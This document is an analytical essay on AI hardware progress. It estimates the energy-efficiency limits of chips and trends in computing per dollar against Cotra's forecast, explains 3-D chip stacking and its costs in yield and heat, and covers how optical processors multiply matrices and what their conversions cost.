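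Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a distribution with a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule on 4-bit numbers and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in each direction. Because the circuitry of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the length of the numbers, a 16-bit operation should take 16 times as much energy, which lowers the estimated limit to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10^12, so this estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

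The estimate is optimistic in one respect, because its lower figure for wire length includes only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, not the much longer path to memory. It also applies only to digital chips that erase information and keep memory separate from logic. A chip that did its arithmetic inside the memory, or recovered the energy of each switching operation, could exceed the estimate.

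Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency has doubled every two years, and its *AI energy use* gives the same rate of roughly 40 per cent a year in 2026. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 16 years, so hardware would reach the limit in about 2039, counting from 2023. One standard deviation moves that date by about five years either way.

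Rubin hasn't visibly narrowed the gap, but the comparison hides most of its progress over the H100, because Rubin's figure counts the power of the whole site and the H100's counts only that of the chip. Rubin performs about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers, which would leave room for a 180-fold improvement, and the 8-bit figure gives a similar answer. The energy efficiency of the world's stock of AI chips is also not far from the H100's. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent to 15 million H100s needed over 10 gigawatts, according to the news site The Decoder. That is at least 670 watts per H100-equivalent, while the H100 itself draws up to 700.

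### What a dollar has bought

AI chips have restored much of the pace at which computing prices fell before they slowed in the years leading up to 2020. The research group AI Impacts estimated that a tenfold fall was taking 10 to 16 years during that slowdown, compared with four years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent, and this was still its current figure in November 2026. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the generation of chips that includes the B300. NVIDIA's GB300, the version of the B300 sold with the company's own host processor, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which also averages about 49 per cent growth a year.

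Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so doubling the speed by halving the length of the numbers does not count as progress in this measure. The 49 per cent must come from other improvements. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman credits more transistors, other improvements in manufacturing and designs specialised for AI, and says shorter number formats add further gains. If Shah is right that transistors have stopped getting cheaper, most of the improvement per dollar has to come from how designers use them.

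Whether prices are ahead of Cotra's forecast also depends on the number format. Her corrected figure of 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar for 2025 grows to 5.0 × 10^18 in 2026. If Rubin runs at half its peak speed, as she assumes real programs do, it provides 8.7 × 10^18 operations per dollar on 8-bit numbers but only 2.0 × 10^18 on 16-bit numbers. It is ahead of the forecast if an 8-bit operation is as useful as a 16-bit one, and behind otherwise. Neither figure accounts for delays in memory or communication between chips, which Epoch AI began to include in an Inference Performance Index in November 2026.

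Profit margins also distort prices. Google's TPU v6e chip provides about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's large margin. NVIDIA could therefore close part of the gap by cutting its price, without better technology.

### Electricity is a small part of the price

Electricity is a small part of a chip's lifetime cost, as it is of the B300's hourly cost. A $30,000 chip that draws one kilowatt for five years uses about $3,500 of electricity at eight cents a kilowatt-hour, so free electricity would lower the total of $33,500 by about a tenth. Ho and colleagues reached a similar result for an H100 at 2023 prices, with electricity at ten cents.

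For current chips, electricity's share of the cost is slightly lower once servers, network and other costs are included. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up 8 per cent of the owner's hourly cost for the B300. Rubin draws 2.5 kilowatts, which costs 25 cents an hour, or 7 per cent of its $3.61 hourly cost. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* puts energy at 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of a data centre.

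A more efficient chip also needs less cooling and power equipment. Assuming a round figure of $12 per watt supported and a 15-year life, Rubin's share of this equipment costs $30,000, or about 23 cents an hour before interest. Adding electricity brings this to 48 cents, or 13 per cent of the hourly cost. Halving Rubin's power use would save about 7 per cent. Even if the equipment cost twice as much, the saving would be only about a tenth.

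Electricity makes up a larger share of the cost as hardware gets cheaper. If everything except electricity were free, an hour of computing on Rubin would still cost 25 cents, so a dollar would buy about 14 times as much computing as now. At today's electricity prices, any larger gain, such as a hundredfold increase, would require more FLOP per joule. Efficiency adds little to the next doubling of FLOP per dollar because electricity is still a small part of the total cost.

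### The 144-fold gain and what it leaves out

Cotra's estimate of the gain still available from silicon over about 20 years multiplies five improvements, which *Transformative AI and Compute* lists.

| Improvement | Factor | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 | Under way, but perhaps no longer lowering the cost per transistor |
| Chips designed for AI, with shorter numbers and faster data movement | 6 | Mostly achieved for arithmetic, not for memory |
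| Research costs spread over longer product cycles | 2 | Not begun |
| Each chip useful for longer before a better one replaces it | 2 | Not begun |
| Larger scale, more specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 | Under way, with part of the benefit going to chip makers |

The sixfold gain from chip design has advanced furthest. Rubin is more than four times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and current chips can also use 4-bit numbers. Designers can't shorten numbers much further, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 chapter of the essay series Situational Awareness, doubts that large gains remain, because chips are already so specialised. Better data movement was also meant to supply part of the gain, but memory fell further behind arithmetic from the B300 to Rubin.

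The two gains from longer product cycles can come only when progress slows. At present NVIDIA replaces its best chip so quickly that research costs fall on a short period of sales and buyers write off their chips within a few years. An old design can stay valuable during a shortage, as the rise in H100 rents in 2026 showed. According to *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, once chips stop improving, other manufacturers will catch up within about ten years, margins will fall, and owners will keep their hardware for decades. The post predicts that this will happen in perhaps 30 years. If its argument is right, the plateau would be gradual, because prices would keep falling for some time after the technology stopped advancing.

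Quarterly spending on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total computing power sold has grown by about 2.5 times a year, faster than performance per dollar. Larger volumes have probably lowered the cost of making each unit of performance, but NVIDIA's margin shows that buyers have not received all of the benefit.

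The last three factors multiply to eight, and they lower the cost of hardware without saving energy. For Rubin, they would reduce the non-electric cost from $3.36 to 42 cents an hour and leave electricity at 25 cents. The total would fall about fivefold instead of eightfold, unless the first two factors also make the chip more efficient.

Even if all five improvements arrive in full, reaching Cotra's million-fold ceiling would require a further 7,000-fold gain, which has no identified source in silicon. That gain is almost 13 doublings, which would take 32 years at one doubling every 2.5 years.

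The energy limit suggests that silicon cannot supply most of it. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules. By the middle estimate of Ho and colleagues, adjusted to 8-bit numbers, that is enough energy for 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the hardware were free, a dollar would therefore buy about 2,400 times what it buys on Rubin today. Cotra's ceiling, a million-fold gain from 2020, is higher. Her corrected 2025 price implies about 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2020, or about 10^17 without the corrections, so the ceiling is between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP per dollar. The lower figure is within the range of error for conventional silicon with almost free hardware. The higher one would require much cheaper electricity, arithmetic on very short numbers, or a machine that uses less energy per operation than CMOS can.

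## What counts as a three-dimensional chip

Stacking lets a manufacturer put more circuitry into a chip without shrinking the transistors. Engineers call several different constructions "three-dimensional", and some of them have been on sale for about ten years. The *Long list of AI questions* asks whether a leading GPU will be 3-D by 2031. The answer is already yes for some of these constructions and almost certainly no for others, and for one it depends on a GPU that NVIDIA plans for 2028.

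### From dies side by side to stacked transistors

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The manufacturer builds transistors on one face of the wafer, adds layers of wiring above them, and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. An ordinary die has many layers of wiring but only one layer of transistors, so engineers consider it flat.

In a 2.5-D package, several dies sit side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that usually contains wiring but no transistors. Wires can be much finer and closer together on an interposer than on a circuit board, so neighbouring dies can exchange far more data. heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Rubin and its planned successor, Rubin Ultra, as 2.5-D designs.

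The memory in these packages is itself three-dimensional. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory dies, often eight or twelve, on top of a base die that controls them. The stack sits next to the processor, which is still flat. NVIDIA's P100 used this memory in 2016, and nearly all leading AI GPUs have used it since.

Some chips go further and put memory and processor in the same stack. AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, does this in its Ryzen X3D desktop processors, which have an extra die of cache, a small and fast memory for data that the processor will soon need again. The cache can be above or below the processor, and in the Ryzen 7 9800X3D it is below (PC Gamer, 2024). Cooling these chips is manageable because the cache gives off little heat, but a GPU with its main memory on top would be much harder to cool.

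In a logic-on-logic stack, both dies contain processing circuits. They could share the same kind of work, or one could do the arithmetic while the other moves the data.

In a monolithic 3-D chip, the manufacturer builds a second layer of transistors directly on top of the first, on the same wafer. Because the manufacturer doesn't have to align separate dies, the vertical connections can be almost as small as ordinary wiring, and a square millimetre could hold millions of them. The main difficulty is that making good silicon transistors normally requires heating the wafer to around 1,000°C, but the finished wiring underneath tolerates only about 400°C. Researchers therefore often build the upper layers from materials they can process at lower temperatures, such as carbon nanotubes.

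The smallest component that can be stacked is the individual transistor. Two transistors that normally sit side by side, such as the two types in a CMOS gate, can be placed one above the other and share wiring. In June 2026, IBM announced a stacked-transistor design called nanostack. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM makes it by bonding two wafers, each with its own transistors. The method resembles bonding two dies, but IBM is stacking transistors to make a denser chip, not combining two finished chips.

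### How manufacturers connect stacked dies

Because a die has circuits on only one face, signals often have to pass through the silicon to reach the next die. They travel through vertical copper wires called through-silicon vias. To make these, manufacturers etch narrow holes deep into the wafer, coat the walls with an insulator and fill the holes with copper. Then they grind the wafer down from the back until the copper is exposed. Each via takes up area that could otherwise hold transistors.

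The older way to join two dies is to put tiny balls of solder, called microbumps, between matching copper pads and melt them. Microbumps are typically 30 to 50 micrometres apart, which allows roughly 400 to 1,100 connections per square millimetre. If they were much closer, melted solder from neighbouring bumps could touch.

Hybrid bonding joins two dies without solder. The manufacturer covers each die with glass (silicon dioxide), sets copper pads into it, and polishes the surface until it is almost perfectly flat, with the copper a few nanometres below the glass. After a treatment that makes the glass stick, a machine aligns the dies and presses them together at about room temperature. The glass surfaces bond immediately, leaving a tiny gap between the pads. Heating the stack to a few hundred degrees closes the gap, because copper expands more than glass, and the pads fuse into continuous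 wires. The bond is called "hybrid" because it joins both glass to glass and copper to copper.

AMD's hybrid-bonded chips have pads about 9 micrometres apart, or roughly 12,000 per square millimetre. Hybrid bonding is difficult because a speck of dust can hold the surfaces apart and spoil many connections at once.

### The MI300X as a borderline case

AMD's Instinct MI300X, an AI GPU that went on sale in December 2023, is the hardest case to classify. It has eight compute dies, which do the arithmetic, and four input/output dies. Each input/output die lies under two compute dies. The compute dies are made with TSMC's 5-nanometre process and the input/output dies with the older 6-nanometre process. They all sit on an interposer alongside eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

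The conference paper *AMD Instinct MI300X Accelerator* lists three techniques in this package: memory stacks joined by microbumps, a 2.5-D interposer and 3-D hybrid bonding. TechInsights' independent *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* also found GPU and input/output dies joined by hybrid bonding above an interposer. AMD calls the combination "3.5D" in the slides in *Enabling heterogenous integration through chiplet architectures* (2024). ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI300X GPU and MI300A APUs Launched for AI Era* reports AMD's view that its earlier experience making millions of simpler processors with stacked cache had made the MI300 much easier to build.

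Whether the MI300X is logic on logic depends on how one classifies the lower dies. Unlike an interposer, they contain many working transistors. Together they hold 256 megabytes of cache, the circuits that control the main memory, and the network that connects all the dies, but they have no circuits for matrix multiplication. According to heise online, manufacturers have so far used 3-D stacking on a large scale only for cache. That seems to overlook the MI300X, and is defensible only if one treats its lower dies as cache with some extra functions.

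The MI300X also has to count as a "leading" GPU, which on paper it did at launch. Its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, compared with about 1.0 × 10^15 for NVIDIA's H100, then the most widely used AI chip. AMD has always sold far fewer AI chips than NVIDIA, so someone who measures leadership by sales could exclude the MI300X. But the question's wording allows for more than one leading GPU, which favours including it. AMD also kept the basic design for its next generation, the Instinct MI350 series, which has eight compute dies on top of two larger input/output dies.

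### NVIDIA's and TSMC's plans

NVIDIA's current GPU, Rubin, is not a stack. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that its first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA said in March that Rubin Ultra would follow in 2027, with four compute dies and a terabyte of memory in each package. Three months later, Shilov relayed a report that NVIDIA had dropped the four-die version because it might be too hard to manufacture (*Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, 2026).

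NVIDIA plans to introduce stacking with Feynman, its generation for 2028. The roadmap lists "die stacking" and custom high-bandwidth memory, for which NVIDIA can design the control circuits itself instead of using the memory maker's base die. heise online reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, confirmed that Feynman would stack several GPU dies. But Ohara (2026), in *「銅配線はまだ重要か? 答えはYesだ」 NVIDIA CEOジェンスンが語った2028年ロードマップとNVLink 8の衝撃*, points out that Huang gave no details in his speech or in the questions afterwards, so only the two phrases on the roadmap are public. NVIDIA's own summary of the speech (2026) doesn't mention stacking.

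Feynman could therefore be one GPU die stacked on another, or something closer to the MI300X. Ohara links Feynman to a 2021 proposal by NVIDIA researchers to assemble GPUs from modules and give the AI version a larger memory system than the version for scientific computing. Such a design could put all the arithmetic on one level and the cache on another.

In December 2024 NVIDIA also presented a more ambitious concept, an AI chip with several tiers of GPU dies, four dies to a tier, with memory stacked above them, a cold plate on top and optical connections at the bottom. This was a research vision with no product date. The analyst Ian Cutress guessed that nothing like it would appear before 2028 to 2030.

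TSMC makes the dies for both companies and also sells the packaging. IEEE Spectrum explains TSMC's two main packaging services using AMD's MI300A, a relative of the MI300X that also contains general-purpose processor cores. CoWoS, the 2.5-D service, places dies and memory on an interposer, while SoIC bonds dies on top of one another. SoIC has spread beyond expensive data centre chips, and TechInsights' *Fabs Unpacked* identifies it in Apple's M5 Pro. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor* reports that Feynman will use SoIC and enter mass production in the second half of 2028, and that TSMC aims to process 50,000 SoIC wafers a month by the end of 2027. Neither NVIDIA nor TSMC has confirmed these details.

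Side-by-side packaging will continue alongside stacking. A stacked GPU still needs an interposer if its main memory sits beside it, as in the MI300X. In October 2026, NVIDIA and the packaging company Amkor set a target of increasing interposer capacity by 300 per cent by the end of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*.

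### Will a leading GPU be 3-D by 2031?

The status of the question in November 2026 differs for each meaning of "3-D":

| Meaning of "3-D" | GPU that qualifies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dies side by side on an interposer | B300, Rubin, MI300X | Already yes, though engineers call this 2.5-D |
| Stacked memory beside the processor | P100 and most later AI GPUs | Already yes |
| Memory and processor in one stack | MI300X, which has cache under its compute dies | Already yes for cache, not for main memory |
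| Logic on logic, of any kind | MI300X, MI350 series | Already yes |
| Arithmetic circuits on at least two bonded levels | None yet, possibly Feynman | Open |
| Monolithic 3-D | None | Very unlikely |
| Stacked transistors | None | Unlikely |

By the usual definition, a three-dimensional chip has stacked layers of active circuitry with vertical connections. The MI300X meets it, so a leading GPU has been 3-D since 2023. Someone who counts only NVIDIA's products as leading would have to wait for Feynman. If production is scheduled for late 2028, Feynman would still be out before 2031 even with a two-year delay.

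The strictest meaning still open is arithmetic on two levels, and whether a chip meets it depends on what NVIDIA means by "die stacking". The schedule is too tight for stacked transistors, because IBM hopes to start production within five years of its announcement, by mid-2031, and a GPU maker would then still have to design and sell a product that uses them.

### What shorter connections gain

Shorter wires take less energy to charge and carry signals sooner. Data that crosses a large die travels a centimetre or two, while the distance to a die underneath can be less than a tenth of a millimetre. The circuits that send and receive the data also use energy, so the energy saving is proportionally smaller than the reduction in length, but it is still large.

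Stacking also allows more connections between dies. Dies that lie side by side can exchange data only across their neighbouring edges, whereas stacked dies can use their whole surface. In the MI300X, each compute die can receive 1,024 bytes from the die below in every clock cycle. With eight compute dies running at 2.1 billion cycles a second, the total is 17.2 × 10^12 bytes per second, over three times the 5.3 × 10^12 that the GPU can read from its main memory. At peak speed on 8-bit numbers, the GPU performs about 490 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte from main memory, and about 150 in the time it takes to read one from the cache in the dies below.

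This helps only with data that fits into the cache. A language model with 100 billion weights takes up 100 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and the cache holds about 0.25% of that. A GPU generating an answer for a single user therefore still reads almost everything from main memory. The cache is more useful in training, where the GPU can often reuse data soon after fetching it.

Little of the MI300X's arithmetic speed comes from stacking. On 16-bit numbers it is 3.4 times as fast as its predecessor, the MI250X, which had two compute dies side by side. Each compute unit (one of the many small processors in the GPU) performs twice as many operations per cycle, there are about 1.4 times as many units, and the clock is about 1.2 times as fast. Stacking could explain only the larger number of units, because it freed area on the compute dies by moving the cache and memory controllers to the level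 below.

Even the saving in energy would do little to lower the price of a training run. Reading a byte from memory takes about 40 picojoules. In the same time, the B300 performs roughly 560 operations and uses about 230 picojoules in total. If stacking eliminated the energy used to read memory, total energy use would fall by about 17 per cent. Electricity, cooling and power equipment account for about an eighth of the hourly cost of a current GPU, so the cost of an operation would fall by only about 2 per cent.

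### Wafers and yield

Stacking doesn't produce transistors more cheaply. Two layers of circuitry need two processed wafers, whether the dies are placed side by side or stacked, and the stack also needs vias and bonding. A monolithic chip uses only one wafer, but the manufacturer still has to carry out the processing steps for each layer of transistors.

Defects add to the cost. Suppose that a processed die costs $200 and that 80 per cent of dies work. A working flat die then costs $200 / 0.8 = $250. If the manufacturer bonds two whole wafers together without testing the dies, both dies work in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of stacks. If bonding succeeds 95 per cent of the time, 61 per cent of stacks work, and each working stack costs $400 / 0.61, or about $660. Each layer therefore costs $330, almost a third more than a working flat die.

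Testing the dies before bonding avoids most of the loss. The manufacturer then bonds only working dies. If two of them are worth $500 together and 95 per cent of bonds succeed, each working stack costs about $526, or $263 per layer. That is 5 per cent more than the flat die, excluding the cost of bonding. The extra cost grows with every level, because a failure at the last bonding step wastes all the dies below.

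AMD reduces these losses in several ways. Each compute die of the MI300X has 40 compute units but uses only 38, so AMD can still sell a die with one or two faulty units. AMD also sorts dies by quality and chooses which ones to combine in a package, which makes the finished processors faster and more uniform. Small dies also have higher yields. If defects are scattered at random and average one per 10 square centimetres, about 90 per cent of one-square-centimetre dies have none, compared with 45 per cent of eight-square-centimetre dies. Dividing a large chip into pieces therefore saves money, and so does making the cache with an older, cheaper process. But a designer can get both savings without stacking the pieces, by placing them side by side.

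### Heat

A chip loses most of its heat through one face, where it touches the cooler. If a GPU die of 8 square centimetres uses 1 kilowatt, 125 watts have to leave through each square centimetre. Stacking an identical die on top doubles this to 250 watts, because the cooled area stays the same. With the same cooler, the temperature difference between the chip's surface and the coolant also doubles, for example from 40 degrees to 80. The die farther from the cooler gets hotter still, because its heat has to pass through the other die and the bond between them.

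Heat therefore limits how much arithmetic a stack can do:

FLOP/s per square centimetre = watts removed per square centimetre × FLOP per joule

Adding a layer changes neither factor on the right, unless the shorter wires save energy. If the cooling is already at its limit, a designer can run both layers at half the clock rate, which produces about the same heat and the same FLOP/s as one layer at full speed. The buyer then pays for twice the silicon to do the same work. Lowering the voltage along with the clock rate saves energy and lets the two layers do more, but each layer still runs slower than it would alone. The extra silicon isn't worth its price while electricity is such a small part of the cost of computing.

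This is also why manufacturers started with cache. heise online reports that heat in the lower dies is the problem chip makers have not yet solved for mass production, and that Feynman could use more than 2,000 watts.

### Simulations and test chips

The most detailed public results on stacking memory on a GPU come from imec, a Belgian research institute for chip technology. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) describes a simulation of a GPU with four stacks of high-bandwidth memory on top of it, each with twelve memory dies, and a cooler above the memory. The simulation used realistic patterns of power use from AI training.

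The GPU reached 141.7°C without countermeasures, compared with 69.1°C for a 2.5-D design under the same cooling. That is too hot for the GPU and even more so for the memory, which stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks faster at higher temperatures. The researchers then removed the base dies of the memory stacks, merged the stacks, added silicon that conducts heat away, cooled the package from both sides and slowed the GPU. Together, these changes lowered the peak temperature to 70.8°C.

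Halving the GPU's clock rate lowered the peak temperature from 120°C to below 100°C but made training steps 28 per cent slower. Training slowed less than the clock did because the GPU spends part of its time waiting for data, and a slower clock doesn't lengthen that wait. imec says the package still outperforms the 2.5-D design because it packs the computing more densely, with four GPUs in one package instead of one or two, but this claim is based on performance per unit of package area. A buyer pays for all four GPUs, their memory and the more elaborate cooling, so the package could perform better per unit of area and still provide fewer FLOP per dollar.

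Some monolithic hardware already exists. At the International Electron Devices Meeting in December 2025, where imec presented its study, a team from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT presented a chip made by the American foundry SkyWater. It has layers of memory and carbon nanotube transistors on top of ordinary silicon transistors. The team measured about four times the performance of a comparable flat chip, and in its simulations taller versions reached up to 12 times on AI workloads. The team also saw a path to improvements of 100 to 1,000 times in energy-delay product, which is the energy a task takes multiplied by the time it takes. This measure makes progress look large, because a chip that is ten times faster and uses a tenth of the energy scores a hundredfold improvement.

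The chip shows that a commercial foundry can build such layers, which were previously made mostly in university laboratories. But SkyWater's processes are about two decades behind those used for current GPUs, and a gain over a flat chip of the same generation may not carry over to a chip like Rubin. The fourfold figure also measures performance, not cost.

IBM's stacked transistors are much closer to the leading edge. According to Lee, the technology fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of IBM's 2-nanometre chip of 2021, and is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient. IBM calls it a 0.7-nanometre process, which is again only a label. The company is still working on thermal problems and on fitting the chips into existing high-performance systems. Bonding two wafers to double the density doesn't halve the cost of a transistor, because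 transistors have to be made on both wafers.

### The gain in FLOP per dollar

None of these results includes a price, so none directly supports a gain in FLOP per dollar. We can still estimate how large the gain could be if stacking cost nothing. Ohara reports that, in the analysis that accompanied NVIDIA's 2021 modular design, limited memory bandwidth accounted for 28 to 30 per cent of AI programs' running time. Unlimited bandwidth would therefore make these programs about 1.4 times as fast. For scientific programs, the gain was only about 5 per cent.

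A 1.4-fold gain is worth having, but it equals only about ten months of ordinary progress, because performance per dollar has lately been growing by 49 per cent a year. The estimate may be too low for present systems, because arithmetic has become faster relative to memory since 2021 and more of the work is now writing answers for users. When a GPU spends nearly all its time reading weights, doubling the memory bandwidth almost doubles its output. Such gains raise the number of operations a dollar buys in practice but leave the peak figure unchanged. Adding more memory stops producing them once the arithmetic circuits are busy all the time.

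The 12-fold gain simulated for monolithic chips is the most optimistic of these results. Cotra's ceiling includes a 7,000-fold gain that she could not attribute to known improvements in silicon. Even if the 12-fold gain applied to the best current GPUs and the extra layers cost nothing, a gap of nearly 600-fold would remain.

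## How optical processors multiply matrices, and what limits them

An optical processor does some of its arithmetic with light, whereas a stacked chip rearranges its circuits but still does all its arithmetic with transistors. Researchers were already reporting optical neural networks in the 1990s, but according to *Photonic advantage of optical encoders*, progress stalled, partly because optical components were large and had to be aligned precisely. Since then, neural networks have become important enough to justify special hardware, and the camera and telecommunications industries have made optical parts much smaller, faster and more efficient.

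Three advantages of light matter more for computing than its speed: it can carry signals that change far faster than those in electronic processors, many beams can work side by side, and the beams lose very little energy as they travel. In *The physics of optical computing*, McMahon (2023) expects that an optical processor will have to combine several of these advantages to beat electronics. McMahon points out that signals in a chip's wires already travel at about a fifth of the speed of light in vacuum, while light in the silicon channels of an optical chip, called waveguides, travels at only about two fifths.

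### Multiplying by dimming

The simplest designs represent a number by the brightness of a beam and a weight by the fraction of the light that a filter lets through. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 0.8 and 0.4, and these four weights:

y_1 = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5

y_2 = 1 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 1.1

Two light sources shine with powers of 0.8 and 0.4 milliwatts. A splitter divides each beam into two equal copies, giving two beams of 0.4 milliwatts and two of 0.2. One copy of each input passes through filters that transmit 50 and 25 per cent, so the first detector receives 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 milliwatts. The other copies pass through filters that transmit 100 and 75 per cent, so the second detector receives 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 milliwatts. Doubling both readings to make up for the splitting gives 0.5 and 1.1.

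The filters do the multiplication, and the detector adds the results, because its current is proportional to the total light that falls on it. A layer with N inputs and N outputs needs N² filters, which all work at the same time.

Weights are often negative but brightness can't be, so designers put the positive and negative weights on separate filters and subtract one detector's reading from the other's. If the inputs can be negative too, the machine must compute four products instead of one.

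### Multiplying by interference

Light is also a wave, and two waves add up if they are in step and cancel if they are half a cycle apart. A wave's amplitude can therefore stand for a positive or a negative number. The usual component for working with amplitudes is the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which mixes two beams, delays one of them slightly, and mixes them again. The delay sets the weights. At one setting, for example, the outputs are

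y_1 = 0.8 x_1 + 0.6 x_2

y_2 = 0.6 x_1 − 0.8 x_2

With inputs of 0.8 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.88 and 0.16. The power of a beam is the square of its amplitude, so the total is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 going in and 0.774 + 0.026 = 0.80 coming out. The device has performed four multiplications and two additions without losing any light. Power is the same whether the amplitude is positive or negative, so the detector has to compare the beam with a reference beam to read the sign of a result.

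An interferometer that loses no light can perform only multiplications that leave the total power unchanged. To multiply by an arbitrary N × N matrix, designers connect many interferometers into two meshes with a row of dimmers between them. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalable and compact photonic neural chip with low learning-capability-loss* that the number of interferometers then grows as N², which seriously limits the size of the matrix. They propose a simpler mesh that needs only about N log₂ N interferometers, or roughly 400 instead of 4,000 for N = 64. The smaller mesh can't represent every matrix, so the network loses some of its ability to learn.

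### Rings and free space

A ring resonator is a tiny loop of waveguide next to a straight one. It captures light whose wavelength fits a whole number of times around the loop. Each input travels at its own wavelength. A ring tuned close to that wavelength diverts some of the light, and the weight determines how much. A single detector then adds up the light from all the wavelengths. Rings take up much less room than interferometers, and many signals can share one waveguide. But a small change in temperature alters the wavelength that fits. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), an overview by staff of the optical chip company Lightelligence, acknowledges this problem.

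Free-space designs send light through air and lenses instead of along a chip. The weights are on a spatial light modulator, a panel of pixels that resembles a liquid-crystal display. One set of lenses spreads each input across a row of pixels, and another gathers each column onto a detector. Because the light can use the third dimension, these machines can be much larger than a flat chip allows, and modulators with around ten million pixels are on sale. McMahon uses white paint as an extreme example of how much arithmetic passive material can do. The paint multiplies the light passing through it by a random matrix with more than a million rows and columns, but it cannot run a trained network because nobody can choose the numbers in that matrix.

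### What the conversions cost

The optical multiplication itself uses very little energy, but the data usually start and finish in electronic memory. For every input, the machine has to read a number from memory, turn it into a voltage with a digital-to-analogue converter, and use the voltage to modulate a beam. For every output, it has to amplify the detector's current, digitize it and store the result.

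In *Optical Transformers*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023) estimated the energy needed for each input and output, using the best components they could find. Each input takes 12.4 picojoules: 2.4 for an 8-bit access to on-chip memory, 10 for digital-to-analogue conversion and about 0.01 for modulation. Each output takes 8 picojoules: 2.4 for amplification, 3.2 for conversion back to digital and 2.4 for storage.

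Multiplying a list of N numbers by an N × N matrix requires N inputs and N outputs, but about 2N² operations. The conversions therefore add up to 20.4N picojoules, and the cost per operation is

20.4N / 2N² = 10.2 / N picojoules

The light itself requires little energy. In simulations, a small language model needed about 290,000 photons per output to match an 8-bit digital chip, and those photons carry less than 0.05 picojoules. This amount stays roughly constant as N grows, because the detector needs a certain total number of photons regardless of how many beams they come from.

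The formula assumes that the weights are already in place. Fetching a weight from a separate memory chip and converting it takes another 18 picojoules by the same estimates. (This is on the low side, since it assumes 1 picojoule to read a bit, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 5.) The table adds this energy for weights that the machine uses once and for weights that it uses 1,000 times before replacing them. All energies in the table are in femtojoules, or thousandths of a picojoule, per operation.

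| N | Weights stay in place | New weights after 1,000 inputs | New weights for every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 159 | 168 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 80 | 89 | 9,100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19 | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 9,000 |

NVIDIA's Rubin uses about 140 femtojoules per 8-bit operation. An optical processor with fixed weights would seem to become more efficient than Rubin at N = 73. If the weights changed every time, it would use more than 60 times as much energy per operation as Rubin at any size.

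McMahon puts the crossover much higher, at N above 10,000, partly because the table leaves out items such as the lasers' waste heat, temperature control and the power needed to hold the weights. The table also assumes the best converter in each category, although nobody has combined them in one large machine. McMahon co-wrote *Optical Transformers*, so the gap reflects the difference between an idealised count of components and a judgement about whole systems, rather than a dispute between rival groups.

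### Why the weights have to stay put

The N in the formula is the size of the optical hardware, not of the neural network's matrix. A chip with N = 64 can handle a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns by dividing it into about 25,000 tiles and working through them. But it has to convert 64 inputs and 64 outputs for each tile, so it needs as many conversions per operation as it would for a 64 × 64 matrix. In *Analog nanophotonic computing going practical* (2023), Giamougiannis, Tsakyridis and colleagues demonstrated this kind of tiling and named the small size of optical hardware and its limited precision as the main obstacles to beating digital processors.

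Loading new weights for each tile takes time as well as energy. Liquid-crystal modulators need about a millisecond to change their pixels. Anderson and colleagues' design would multiply a matrix by a list every 0.1 nanoseconds, so it could do ten million of these multiplications in the time it takes to replace the weights. Even a modulator that switched instantly would have to wait for the weights to arrive from memory, just as a GPU does.

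An optical processor that held an entire model would avoid this wait, which matters most when the model generates an answer for a single user. But holding a model with 530 billion weights would require 53,000 modulators of ten million pixels each.

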